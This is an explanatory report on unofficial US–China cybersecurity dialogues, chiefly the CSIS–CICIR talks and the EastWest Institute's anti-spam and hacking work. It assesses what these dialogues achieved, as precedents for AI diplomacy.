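# Unofficial US–China dialogues on cybersecurity and biosecurity as precedents for AI

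## What are unofficial US–China dialogues?

Unofficial US–China dialogues are meetings at which scholars, scientists, former officials and often current officials from the two countries discuss subjects that their governments find hard to address formally. Think tanks, universities and science academies host the meetings. The dialogues have covered nuclear weapons and trade, and they expanded to hacking and biological risk in about 2009 and to artificial intelligence (AI) later. What participants say does not bind either government.

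One unofficial dialogue took place in January 2017, when a small group of American academics and government representatives spent 36 hours in Beijing to discuss hacking with Chinese counterparts. It was the tenth round of a series run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace*, by two of the American participants (Sulmeyer and Chang, 2017), lists who attended on the Chinese side: people from the foreign and defence ministries, the internet regulator and the national computer emergency team, others linked to the security services through think tanks, and a handful of independent researchers. All participants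 had agreed not to publicise the details so that they could speak candidly, and Sulmeyer and Chang published three general impressions without naming anyone.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats and scholars sort talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments, which can be secret. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), for example, counts Henry Kissinger's secret trips to Beijing in the early 1970s as Track I. Track II means talks among people outside government, such as scholars, scientists and former officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials join them, usually in a private capacity, so they speak for themselves and do not commit their ministries to anything.

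The phrase "Track II" dates from 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville and his colleague William Davidson published an article on unofficial diplomacy. They described such diplomacy as open-minded and often altruistic. Wheeler, who reviewed the nuclear talks with China for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, thinks altruism is an aspiration rather than a requirement. He notes that people take part for many reasons, including to promote their own views.

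The same meeting may be called both Track II and Track 1.5 because there is no agreed number of officials that separates the two. Wheeler says there is "no hard-and-fast rule", and that people sometimes still say Track II when only a few officials attend. Attendance can also change over time. The nuclear talks with Chinese experts that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency began funding in 2004 started close to Track II and became Track 1.5 as more officials came. The research organisation RAND put the CSIS–CICIR series under the heading "Track Two" in *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, but conceded that Track 1.5 might be more accurate. Track 1.5 is surely the more accurate label, since the notice that CSIS (2011) posted about the May 2011 round lists the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security on the US side, and the foreign ministry, the police ministry and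 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, on the Chinese side.

The labels also don't fit both countries equally well. All the Chinese institutions that Wheeler found in the nuclear talks had some affiliation with China's national security organisations, so a Chinese "scholar" may have closer ties to the state than an American one.

Even an ordinary Track II meeting can reach officials directly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, has convened economists and business leaders from both countries since 2010, and held the 31st round in April 2026. It passes the group's written conclusions to both governments. After many of the rounds held in the United States, the Chinese delegation has travelled to Washington to meet officials at the Treasury, the State Department and elsewhere.

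### Why nobody is quoted

The best-known rule for such meetings is the Chatham House Rule, named after a London institute. It lets participants use what they hear but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. "Off the record" is stricter, and Chatham House reserves it for events where its own rule gives too little protection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), by another American participant, describes the January 2017 round as off the record and offers only broad takeaways. In practice, both accounts treat the restriction as allowing people to report general themes but not names or details.

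Unofficial dialogues let participants speak more freely. An official can suggest an idea without committing a ministry to it, or admit that colleagues at home disagree. The fullest description of this is in Santoro and Gromoll (2020), *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, a review of the nuclear series that began in 2004. At the start of every round, the organisers reminded participants that they were speaking privately and that no one should quote them by name. Early on, the Chinese delegates still read out prepared talking points. It took roughly three to five years before they would say that Beijing was reviewing or debating a given policy. From the late 2000s they began to contradict one another in front of the Americans. Anonymity was probably not the only reason, since the same people were meeting about twice a year and spoke most freely in small groups and role-playing exercises.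 No one assumed that they had complete freedom to speak.

When accounts don't identify speakers, outsiders have trouble interpreting their remarks and can't ask them to clarify. Both American accounts of the 2017 round report that Chinese participants doubted claims about who was behind particular hacks, but neither specifies whether the doubters came from the defence ministry, the internet regulator or a university. This matters because a ministry official may be repeating an instruction, while an independent researcher may be giving a technical opinion. Written records can also become less public. The National Committee's economic dialogue posted consensus agreements for rounds up to January 2019, but the committee describes the notes from the next two rounds as internal.

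### Terms from cybersecurity and biology

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army had taken part in more than 100 intrusions across 20 sectors of the US economy. RAND's analysts call this the first public case for tracing such theft to the Chinese government. Until then Chinese officials could answer that they could not police all of the country's 600 million internet users, but that is a weak defence for the actions of the government's own soldiers. Any agreement to stop hacking depends on attribution, because a government that rejects every finding about its own hackers cannot be held to the agreement.

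Commercial cyber-espionage is state hacking that steals business secrets to help the state's own companies. In 2014, US prosecutors charged PLA officers with hacking, alleging that they had taken cash-flow figures, production costs and lawyers' messages from SolarWorld, a solar manufacturer in a trade dispute with China. Traditional espionage is spying on governments and their defences. The theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015, is an example, although China denied any part in it. Washington wanted Beijing to accept that commercial espionage is illegitimate and traditional espionage is normal. RAND's analysts point out that under this position, the United States would have to concede that the theft of its personnel records was no less legitimate than its own spying.

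Some cases fall in between. The F-35 fighter's designs were stored on the computers of a private company, Lockheed Martin, but they are military secrets. Chinese hackers apparently broke into the *New York Times* after it reported on the wealth of their prime minister's family. An American would call that an attack on the press, but RAND's analysts suggest that a government afraid of unrest over corruption might see it as a matter of national security.

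Three terms in biology overlap enough to cause trouble in negotiations, where a delegation may agree to discuss laboratory accidents without agreeing to discuss weapons. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous organisms, or their accidental release, for example by using sealed cabinets to keep laboratory workers from catching the viruses they study. Biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of organisms, materials and biological knowledge, as when a company that makes DNA to order checks that a customer is not assembling the smallpox virus. Dual-use research has legitimate ends but could also be used to cause harm. For example, health agencies can use an experiment on the mutations that let bird flu spread among mammals to learn what to watch for, but an attacker could use the same results to learn what to build.

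### Official relations from 2009 to November 2026

The unofficial talks ran alongside official relations that repeatedly broke down and resumed.

- **2009:** China, facing US complaints about hacking, proposed unofficial cyber talks; RAND dates the first CSIS–CICIR session to December.
- **2011:** The two presidents agreed that cybersecurity was an important bilateral issue, according to the website China-US Focus.
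- **2013:** The governments agreed to open an official cyber dialogue, and Edward Snowden began releasing documents on US hacking.
- **May 2014:** The United States indicted five PLA officers, and China suspended the official Cyber Working Group.
- **June 2015:** A yearly high-level dialogue produced 127 listed outcomes and no cyber agreement, as Segal (2015) noted.
- **September 2015:** Both governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support commercial cyber-espionage.
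- **December 2015:** Official cybercrime talks opened, the first formal cyber discussions since May 2014 by the account in The Diplomat's *China US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016).
- **December 2016:** Ministers held a third round and endorsed continuing, as Defense Daily reported.
- **2018:** A trade war began, with successive rounds of tariffs.
- **2019:** The US side suspended the unofficial nuclear dialogue that it had funded since 2004.
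- **Early 2020:** COVID-19 stopped travel; the National Committee's economists met online from July 2020 and in person again in January 2023.
- **February 2023:** The United States shot down an alleged Chinese spy balloon, which largely froze top-level contact for months, according to the South China Morning Post.
- **2025:** President Trump escalated the trade war, and China answered with export controls on rare earths.
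- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and chartered boards for trade and investment.
- **September 2026:** Chinese and US trade negotiators held a first AI dialogue under their consultation mechanism, as the commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).
- **Late September 2026:** At a Washington summit the two leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported from the White House fact sheet.
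- **16 November 2026:** The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, over Chinese objections.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

A policy change on this list that came soon after an unofficial meeting doesn't prove that the meeting influenced it. Governments also hear from embassies, companies and intelligence services, and the policy may have changed for reasons nobody at the meeting knew about.

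### The evidence, and what would count as a result

Participants wrote most of the accounts of these dialogues. Santoro helped to organise the nuclear dialogue that he and Gromoll reviewed, and Gromoll attended many of its rounds. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which provided almost all the funding for the talks, also sponsored the review. Some of the meeting reports it draws on remain unpublished. Santoro and Gromoll report the organisers' verdict that the series was a "win-win", which is weak evidence of its success. Their admission that the series failed to lead to official talks, one of its main aims, is more credible because they had no obvious reason to invent it.

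Few agendas are public, and nobody keeps a full register of the dialogues. Wheeler found no body inside or outside the US government that regularly tracked security talks of this kind. One survey counted 269 Track II dialogues on all subjects in the Asia-Pacific in 2008, but the survey then closed. Sources differ even on basic facts. CSIS's notice gives 2010 as the launch year of its talks with CICIR, but the two institutes' 2012 joint statement, reproduced in part in Lawfare's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, dates their meetings from 2009.

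Failed channels are even harder to see. Hosts have little reason to write the history of a series that ended after two meetings, so the surviving record probably makes these dialogues look more successful than they were. Advocates have made the dialogues harder to assess by being vague. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a guide for philanthropists and government funders, says public discussions of Track II are "often extremely fuzzy" about how "building trust" is supposed to change what states do.

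It helps to ask what specific results a dialogue produced, and documents are the easiest to verify. For example, American and Chinese scientists published a shared glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008. Anyone can read it, though its existence does not prove that officials ever used it.

A working contact point is a better sign, if people use it. After the 2015 commitment, the two governments took almost nine months to set up an email address for reporting cyber incidents, which drew some mockery. By January 2017, Chinese participants in the Beijing meeting were claiming that it had handled more than 2,000 incidents. That would be a real achievement, but the official talks would deserve the credit, and the number comes from unnamed speakers.

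Policy change is the most important effect a dialogue can have and the hardest to attribute to it. In 2013, many Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue told the Americans that they would recommend that Beijing hold official talks. Beijing kept refusing, which was one reason the US side suspended the series in 2019. Persuading participants is therefore not the same as changing their government's policy. To make a convincing claim of influence, a researcher would need to trace how the discussion led to the decision and address other explanations for it.

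The remaining kind of result is better knowledge of the other side. In the nuclear talks, Americans discovered that their word "deterrence" sounded like blackmail to the Chinese, and the two groups needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of such basic concepts. Wheeler judged such gains modest, slow and cumulative, and did not expect talks to reveal anything China wanted to hide. This knowledge is also mostly unwritten, so an outsider can test it only when someone recorded an assessment of the other side before events showed whether it was right.

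## What did the CSIS–CICIR cyber talks do?

Between 2009 and 2017, the CSIS–CICIR series brought American and Chinese cyber specialists together for at least eleven formal rounds, and more officials joined over time. The two institutes published a joint statement and ran exercises in which each side talked through its response to a cyberattack. American participants learned about Chinese positions in detail. Nobody has shown that the meetings changed either government's policy.

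### Eleven rounds and two long gaps

The joint release dates the start of the series to 2009, while the CSIS notice dates it to 2010. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a RAND study (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos 2016), places the first session in Washington and describes regular meetings in Beijing in spring or summer and in Washington in early winter. On that schedule, a first meeting in December 2009 would put the fourth in Beijing in mid-2011, which is where and when CSIS held it. The 2010 date is therefore probably only a few weeks off.

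| Round | Date | Place | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2009 | Washington | Followed a Chinese proposal for talks |
| 4 | 30–31 May 2011 | Beijing | Probably included the first scenario exercise |
| 5 | December 2011 | Washington | Second scenario exercise |
| 6 | June 2012 | Beijing | Joint release came out the same year |
| 8 | May 2013 | Probably Beijing | Last round before a 21-month gap |
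| 9 | February 2015 | Washington | Official cyber talks still suspended |
| 10 | January 2017 | Beijing | Two American accounts |
| 11 | November 2017 | Not public | First round under President Trump |

Harold and colleagues attribute the gap after May 2013 to the official talks that began that year. Once the governments had their own working group, they may have seen less need for an unofficial one. But the unofficial talks did not restart when China walked out of the working group in May 2014, and neither group met for about nine months. The ninth round took place before official cyber talks resumed, so the series did eventually give the two sides somewhere to meet. The tenth round came almost two years later, after Obama and Xi had made their September 2015 promise on commercial cyber-espionage.

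No public account of a round after November 2017 has surfaced, but this is weak evidence that the talks ended, because participants had no duty to publish anything. James Lewis, a former diplomat, led the American side. In October 2026 his CSIS staff biography, *James Andrew Lewis*, still described him in the present tense as leading a dialogue with CICIR. Staff biographies often go out of date, though, and this one gives no meeting dates.

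### Who attended and how the sessions ran

CICIR, which has ties to Chinese intelligence, staffed the Chinese side. CSIS recruited Americans from think tanks across Washington, along with academics and technical experts. In May 2011, people from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology attended alongside diplomats, police and soldiers. US intelligence officials also used the meetings for informal contact, according to *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012), a story the *Mail & Guardian* reprinted from the London *Guardian*.

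Lewis told the *Guardian* that officials "start out as observers and become participants", and that much the same happened on the Chinese side. He also said that CSIS coordinated the scenario exercises with the State and Defense departments. The US government's role in at least part of the programme therefore went beyond having officials attend. Neither department would say which of its officials took part.

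The agenda was broad for meetings that lasted about two days. By May 2011 the participants had covered internet governance, sovereignty, norms of behaviour, the use of force and possible joint measures, and many of these subjects came up again in later rounds. Adam Segal, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who attended in 2012 and twice in 2017, wrote that the January 2017 discussion of bilateral relations "covered little new ground".

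### The scenario exercises

Two of the rounds in 2011 included an exercise about an imaginary attack. In Beijing, each side described what it would do if it were hit by a sophisticated computer virus such as Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In Washington that December, the organisers added the assumption that everyone knew the attack had come from the other side. Lewis said that the first exercise went well and the second "not so well".

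He didn't explain why. IEEE Spectrum's *US and China Engaged in Secret Cyber War Games?* suggests, while acknowledging that this is an inference, that the PLA's participants disliked the possible American response if Washington identified China as the attacker. Another possible reason is that the second exercise required the Chinese to assume, for the sake of argument, that a victim can trace an attack to a government, a claim Chinese participants disputed throughout the series.

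The purpose was to stop a cyber incident from turning into a military confrontation. Lewis noted that US and Chinese forces operate close to each other and thought the odds of miscalculation were high. If each government knows roughly how the other would react, it is less likely to mistake a defensive step for preparation for war. In his Council on Foreign Relations post on the January 2017 round, Segal wrote that the exercises let each side explain what cooperation and communication it would expect from other governments after an attack.

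Segal also objected to the press calling these exercises "war games". In a war game, opposing teams normally make moves against each other and an umpire decides what happens. No published account of the CSIS–CICIR exercises mentions moves, umpires or simulated networks. Participants sat at a table and described how they would react. The label suggests two militaries rehearsing a conflict, when the organisers were trying to prevent one. The press didn't entirely invent the label, though, since the *Guardian* quoted Lewis using it. The *Guardian* called the exercises discreet, and IEEE Spectrum later called them secret, even though CSIS posted a notice about its May 2011 meeting on its own website.

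### The 2012 joint release

The two institutes summarised their first six formal meetings in a joint release in 2012. Lawfare reproduced the introduction, in which the institutes said they wanted to reduce misperceptions, explain how each government organises its cyber work and find areas for cooperation. They grouped the issues under "Areas of General Agreement" and "Unresolved Areas". They also claimed that their agreements had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries", but the introduction contains no example of this.

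The closest account of the contents is *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012), a news article that draws on an interview with Segal and a summary of the June 2012 meeting. Lemos did not identify the summary, but it may be the joint release.

**Cyberweapons.** Both groups agreed that restricting attack programs and cooperating more closely on security were in their countries' interests, but they acknowledged large obstacles. The agreement left hard questions open. During the series, Chinese participants asked "What is a cyberweapon?", according to Harold and colleagues. Some also asked whether governments should ban weapons that can't distinguish military from civilian targets, and whether anyone could mark malicious code, as manufacturers mark explosives, so that investigators could trace its source.

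**Crisis communication.** The participants recognised that the two countries lacked channels for use in a cyber crisis. *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, an undated post by Segal whose news references fit the June 2012 round, described "worrying confusion" about how many hotlines already existed. There were at least two, and the Americans considered them basically useless. Segal thought the governments needed to set up official contacts and procedures beforehand, because summoning an ambassador takes too long when an attack unfolds in hours. But he told Lemos that China faced significant domestic barriers to building an effective channel.

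The groups discussed how to reduce the risk of attacks by third parties. Each side also worried that the other might hide a backdoor (a secret means of entry) in equipment it sold. Neither problem had an easy solution.

The Chinese participants were annoyed that Washington had not engaged with the International Code of Conduct for Information Security, which China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had circulated at the United Nations. Segal paraphrased their question as "Isn't there anything in the International Code that you like?" The dispute was partly over vocabulary. American officials used "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers and networks, while the code's "information security" could also cover what people say online, so a government could present censorship as a security measure. The United States also expected the code to weaken its position in managing the internet.

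The United States wanted China to crack down on citizens who stole American companies' intellectual property. China wanted the United States to give up some control of the internet and stop militarising cyberspace. Segal expected neither side to make concessions. The word "citizens" left open whether the thieves worked for the Chinese state, which was the most contentious question.

After six rounds, the groups had not agreed on any limit to cyber-espionage against governments or companies. China had proposed the talks in 2009 to counter American complaints about hacking, and that dispute remained unresolved. The participants found it easier to name areas for possible cooperation. Chinese analysts suggested fighting crime and protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but added that conditions might not yet be right.

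Segal also recorded that at least one Chinese analyst seemed to treat everything in American newspapers as official US policy. Participants on the Chinese side cited a story that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had admitted to hacking al-Qaeda websites in Yemen. Later reports clarified that the State Department had instead bought advertisements. An American at such a meeting can correct this kind of mistake, though Segal didn't record whether anyone changed their mind.

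### RAND's view of the first nine rounds

Harold and colleagues at RAND found that the nine rounds up to February 2015 were marked "more by continuity than change." Participants were mostly still expressing the positions they had brought six years earlier. Harold and colleagues cite no minutes and name no speakers, so readers can't check this against a transcript. Segal's posts, however, describe similar arguments in 2012 and 2017.

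The Chinese participants based their case on China's dependence on the United States. They said that China's credit-card and airline-reservation systems were housed there, that its emergency communications relied on an American company, and that its offices ran on Microsoft software. They recalled that a Microsoft upgrade in 2008 had turned many Chinese screens dark, and that a US court had closed a Chinese website in 2012 at Microsoft's request. They argued that because the United States dominated cyberspace, it had less to fear than anyone else and its complaints were groundless.

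Parts of this argument were wrong. Chinese participants believed that the US government controlled internet domains such as .com and .org, but Harold and colleagues point out that they confused where the domains were headquartered with who controlled them. The accurate parts don't support the conclusion either, because a country can dominate the internet and still have its companies robbed. The argument does explain why American assurances had little effect. The US military said the main job of its new Cyber Command was defence, but Chinese participants paid at least as much attention to what the command would be able to do.

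Chinese participants' views did change in some ways. They became less worried that China could not cope with the internet's effects on its society. They also rarely tied their complaints about American support for dissident material online to American complaints about hacking. And they stopped suspecting that Cyber Storm, a series of US Department of Homeland Security exercises, was preparation for an American-initiated cyberwar. The talks were supposed to correct misperceptions of this sort, but Harold and colleagues don't credit them with correcting this one, and the Chinese may simply have noticed that no war followed the exercises.

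The Chinese participants understood why the Americans were upset about commercial cyber-espionage, but refused to discuss whether it was legitimate in a world where governments routinely spy on one another.

The RAND team heard more in Beijing in May 2015, when it interviewed Chinese officials, current and retired PLA officers, think-tank experts and academics. Only one person flatly denied that China hacked companies for commercial gain. Two seemed to concede it by arguing that Americans exaggerated how much stolen intellectual property had contributed to China's growth. When the interviewers explained that Washington found commercial espionage particularly objectionable, most respondents did not dispute this and a couple seemed to agree. One senior respondent considered spying for national security worse. These answers look more candid than the dialogue, but some respondents may have stayed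 silent out of politeness, and nothing shows that the interviewees had attended the rounds.

The interviews also suggest why positions barely moved. Almost none of the interviewees could name a specific concession that China wanted from the United States. One thought that cyber issues were among Washington's top five concerns about the relationship but probably not among Beijing's top ten. Harold and colleagues concluded that the Chinese saw cyber talks mainly as a way to calm American irritation, which would give them good reason to keep attending but little reason to compromise.

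The RAND team also asked its interviewees about a proposal that each country refrain from attacking or spying on the other's critical infrastructure. Many were receptive, but attribution was an obstacle because the United States believed it could catch China cheating, while China did not believe it could catch the United States. Two senior interviewees suggested a standing working group that could prepare proposals between formal negotiations or jointly examine hacking claims. Harold and colleagues thought informal groups could do such technical work, but that any lasting result would have to come from official talks.

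### What the Americans heard in January 2017

The tenth round met shortly after the US government blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee during the 2016 election. The subject wasn't on the agenda, but it kept coming up. The case was a good test of Chinese views because, for once, the participants could discuss attribution and punishment without having to defend their own government.

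They were still sceptical about attribution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations post, they were unimpressed by the technical evidence that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had released, as were many security specialists elsewhere. Sulmeyer and Chang heard two more sweeping claims that are hard to reconcile, that attribution is nearly impossible and that only the United States can do it. China had even appealed to the United States to share its attribution technology, and the two Americans remarked that this made the ability sound as though it came from a magic device. Both had worked in government, one at the Pentagon and the other in Congress, and they acknowledged that this might bias them towards thinking attribution feasible.

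Segal offered two explanations for the Chinese position. China may have lacked the technical ability, and it also had a strategic interest in casting doubt on American findings. Some American experts the RAND team interviewed in 2015 believed the doubts were mere talking points, because Chinese hackers were often sloppy enough to trace easily. The Chinese participants did show some interest in having a neutral third party attribute attacks, an idea Harold and colleagues had discussed. That would be a way to test whether their doubts were sincere.

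Some on the Chinese side thought the US response was too late and too weak to deter anyone, since Washington had only expelled a few diplomats and imposed some sanctions. The Chinese side also objected in principle to any unilateral sanctions, which it saw as an obstacle to international cooperation on norms. It isn't clear whether the same people held both views.

Chinese participants held to the principle less firmly when questioned. They told Sulmeyer and Chang that countries should settle such disputes bilaterally or multilaterally, but struggled with harder cases, such as what to do if an international body ruled against a state's claim to sovereignty. Eventually they "implicitly acknowledged" that any country with the means, including China, might respond unilaterally. As "implicitly" indicates, this is the Americans' interpretation, and no Chinese account is available to confirm it.

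Some of the Chinese also enjoyed the Americans' discomfort. They felt that the United States was experiencing what it had done to others, and they cited fake news during the election to justify China's internet controls. Some seemed to expect Washington to tone down its criticism of Chinese censorship. They also complained about foreign coverage of China's new cybersecurity law and praised the United States for giving up its oversight of the internet's address system. This partly met their 2012 demand that Washington relinquish some control of the internet, though they worried about political interference under Trump.

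### The November 2017 round

Much of the next round concerned the United Nations. A group of government experts there had agreed on reports about state behaviour in cyberspace in 2013 and 2015 but failed to do so in June 2017. The main dispute was over how international law applies, including the right of self-defence. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, reported that Chinese speakers suggested several ways forward:

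- a General Assembly resolution on what the group had achieved so far
- a new UN forum open to more countries
- continuing the expert group as it was
- a cyber version of the UN committee on outer space, whose work led to the Outer Space Treaty

Segal thought the United States was most likely to accept a continuation of the expert group. He considered an open forum unworkable because the group had already failed to agree after growing from 20 countries to 25, and Washington did not want a treaty. One Chinese representative played down the deadlock, saying the experts had agreed on "90 or even 95 percent". Chinese participants also disliked an American plan to work with smaller groups of "likeminded" countries, which one of them warned would deepen divisions. The discussion was useful to an American diplomat because it showed that the Chinese participants wanted the UN process to continue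 and were flexible about its form. Its value depended on how closely the speakers reflected their government's thinking, which is unclear from Segal's account.

The Chinese would not discuss military cyber operations. When Americans asked whether articles in Chinese military journals reflected official thinking, the Chinese told them to read only official documents, such as the white paper on military strategy. Segal said the white paper gives no guidance on how to signal intentions or control escalation. The US military seemed willing to start with a "gentle agenda" of objectives and missions, but the Chinese preferred to make "full use" of existing channels.

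Segal blamed the November 2017 refusal on continuing anger over the indictment of PLA officers. That may be part of the reason, but Chinese participants had also resisted calls for transparency in 2012, two years before the indictment, arguing that openness is harder for the weaker side. In 2011 the two sides had at least discussed their responses to an attack. If the 2017 refusal was typical of the later rounds, the talks had become less useful on the subject where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

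The Americans also gave what Segal understood as a mild warning about "backsliding" on the 2015 promise. He didn't hear a Chinese reply.

### Did the talks produce results?

The joint release gave officials a list of disputes to work from. The institutes also claimed that their agreements directly promoted cooperation between the US and China. That is much harder to accept, because they had an interest in claiming it and Lemos's account of the June 2012 meeting describes shared aims but few practical steps.

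Participants in the series saw the need for a contact point in 2012, but the series did not create a working one. The incident mailbox that the Chinese praised in January 2017 came from the official cybercrime talks.

The official working group is the most plausible example of the CSIS–CICIR talks affecting policy before 2015. Participants stressed the need for official points of contact in June 2012, and the governments opened formal cyber talks in 2013. But the governments had strong reasons to talk without prompting from think tanks. Mandiant published its evidence against a PLA unit in February 2013, and hacking was the top item at the presidents' summit that June. Harold and colleagues don't credit the series with the working group, and no public account traces a path from the series to the group.

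The talks did best at improving participants' knowledge of the other side, though this can be shown only for the Americans, since Chinese participants have left no comparable public accounts. In 2012 Lewis judged that Chinese officials who favoured cooperation were weaker than those who favoured conflict, and Segal expected no movement on intellectual property theft. They were right for three years. After interviews in May 2015, Harold and colleagues at RAND concluded that the Chinese had no set of demands for which they would trade away commercial espionage. That September Xi accepted the American position on commercial espionage. Harold and colleagues called the agreement "surprising", although they had heard some hints, including a senior interviewee's remark that China would not let a single issue obstruct the whole relationship. Years of talks had taught the Americans a good deal about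 what Chinese experts thought, but this was a poor guide to what Xi would decide.

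## What did other unofficial cyber talks produce?

Other American hosts chose narrower agendas than the CSIS–CICIR series, which took on espionage and the use of force early. The EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, began with junk email and helped produce a list of 46 practices for fighting it. Harvard's Belfer Center worked through a crisis scenario with people linked to the Chinese military. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations started a dialogue on the digital economy that sends joint recommendations to both governments. These talks produced more documents than the CSIS–CICIR series, but no public evidence shows that they changed what operators or governments do.

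### Why the EastWest Institute began with spam

The EastWest Institute first brought Americans and Chinese together on cyber issues in 2009. Its partner was the Internet Society of China, an industry association that also supports government policymaking. According to the institute's *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China* (2012), the early consultations persuaded it to start with civilian subjects and move on to more sensitive ones. Karl Rauscher, the institute's chief technology officer, said in Dark Reading's *U.S., China Team To Fight Spam* that spam was chosen because the two countries distrusted each other and needed a subject with "clear mutual intent". In a joint news release with the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group (MAAWG, 2011), an industry body that fights spam, he also said that China had recently made great progress against spam, so its experts could discuss a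 success rather than defend their country.

*Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011) estimated that spam made up about 90% of all email. Some spam carries malicious code that, when the recipient opens the message, can take over the computer and add it to a botnet, a network of infected machines that hackers control remotely. The botnet's operators sell its capacity to send more spam, and the proceeds help pay for identity theft and fraud. Blocking spam therefore removes both a route of infection and a source of criminal income.

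Filtering bulk email would have done much less against the hacking that most angered Washington. Dark Reading described the intrusions at Google, Intel and Adobe as targeted and stealthy, with the attackers staying inside a company's network for long periods.

Political differences arose even over spam. The Chinese experts listed messages that "may cause social instability" among its harms, and the EastWest Institute's 2012 paper notes that China also uses spam filters for political censorship. US free speech protections kept authorities from simply ordering internet providers to cut off botnets, which frustrated Chinese officials.

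The experts defined spam as electronic messages that are uninvited, high in volume and widely distributed. This let them agree on a definition without discussing what content should be allowed. But they said they aimed to reduce messages that are illegal where they are sent or where they are received, which seems to include mass mailings that Chinese law bans for their political content.

### How the expert teams worked

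Rauscher led the American group and Zhou Yonglin of the Internet Society of China led the Chinese one. Zhou also headed the operations department of China's national computer emergency team, so he was not simply an industry representative. The two led 19 Chinese and 13 American experts, including employees of Tencent, China Telecom, Google, AT&T and Comcast. The groups held about 50 meetings, some online, and the two leaders periodically briefed officials in Beijing and Washington.

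The teams reviewed more than a hundred factors that might affect spam, from spammers' motives to network design. The Chinese scored each possible change for its merit in theory and in practice, while the Americans scored it for desirability and effectiveness. Only changes above the midpoint on all four scores went forward, so each side had a veto and the surviving changes were bound to be fairly uncontroversial. When they marked an idea down, the Americans usually considered it undesirable and the Chinese usually considered it impractical.

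Both sides learned things they hadn't expected. Many of the Americans were surprised that the Chinese didn't want government intervention to be the main solution. The Chinese complained that some US-based anti-spam organisations were biased against Chinese internet addresses and didn't explain their decisions to network operators.

Rauscher and Zhou made two recommendations. Network operators and email providers from both countries, along with their peers elsewhere, should set up a forum for regular cooperation. They should also voluntarily follow the 46 practices where these suited their networks. For example:

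- Internet providers should consider blocking, by default, the channel (port 25) through which infected home computers send mail directly, with exceptions for customers who run a mail server.
- Providers should disable an account once hackers have taken it over and begun using it to send spam.
- Operators should use feedback loops across borders, so that a provider whose customers receive spam can alert the provider it came from.
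- Operators should try to catch spam close to its source, because each network that carries it bears a cost.

### Did operators adopt the recommendations?

Rauscher and Zhou proposed sensible tests of success: whether companies named points of contact, the forum opened, operators implemented the practices and both countries sent less spam. No public record has surfaced of any operator adopting a practice because of the report. Adoption would be hard to attribute to the report anyway, since the teams included only practices that somebody already used, so a company that follows all 46 today may have followed many of them before 2011.

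Chinese spam was already falling, so a further fall would not show that the talks had reduced it either. Rauscher and Zhou reported that the amount reaching the United States from China had dropped in each of the previous three years. The Internet Society of China dates its anti-spam work to 2001 and its complaints centre to 2008. eWeek's *Spammers May Be Hoping for Looser China Net Policies* describes another cause. In December 2009 China stopped individuals from registering web addresses ending in .cn, and researchers at the security company Symantec saw spam using those addresses decline rapidly.

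The talks' most plausible practical result was to put engineers in touch with one another. Michael O'Reirdan, MAAWG's chairman, told Dark Reading that Chinese internet providers had been "difficult to access" until the EastWest Institute reached them. He was in a good position to know, but he wasn't neutral, because he was helping to launch the report. Such contacts weren't entirely new, though. *China Anti-Spam Workshop* (Cox and Crocker, 2004) describes workshops that the Internet Society of China held in Beijing and Xi'an seven years before the report. The society had also signed an anti-spam memorandum with AOL, eBay, Microsoft and Yahoo, according to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Rauscher and Zhou claimed that theirs was the first joint effort by Chinese and American experts on a major cyber problem, but these earlier contacts make that doubtful.

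The EastWest Institute planned to use a June 2011 summit in London to discuss how to set up the forum. When it promoted the report again in November 2013, it mentioned neither a forum nor any operator. It cited a *New York Times* editorial, which it said had called the report recommended reading for Obama and Xi. As quoted in the institute's *Preventing a U.S.-China Cyber War* (2013), the editorial gave slightly milder praise, calling the spam proposal "worth considering".

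### The follow-up on hacking

Rauscher and Zhou next spent two years on hacking, which was much closer to what the governments were arguing about. They released an executive summary with ten recommendations at a conference in Silicon Valley in November 2013, according to the EastWest Institute's *Harmful Hacking and Other Cyber Challenges* (2013).

Route Fifty's *Can't the United States and China just get along in cyberspace?* (2013) summarised the main ideas. The two governments should separate humanitarian systems from other targets online, much as armies are supposed to spare hospitals. They should accept that spies will go after national security targets in cyberspace as they do elsewhere. Potential victims should defend themselves adequately instead of just complaining after a breach.

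Rauscher and Zhou blamed neither country for particular attacks and did not ask either to stop hacking. That probably helped them agree on a text, but the text left out the main American complaint, the theft of business secrets.

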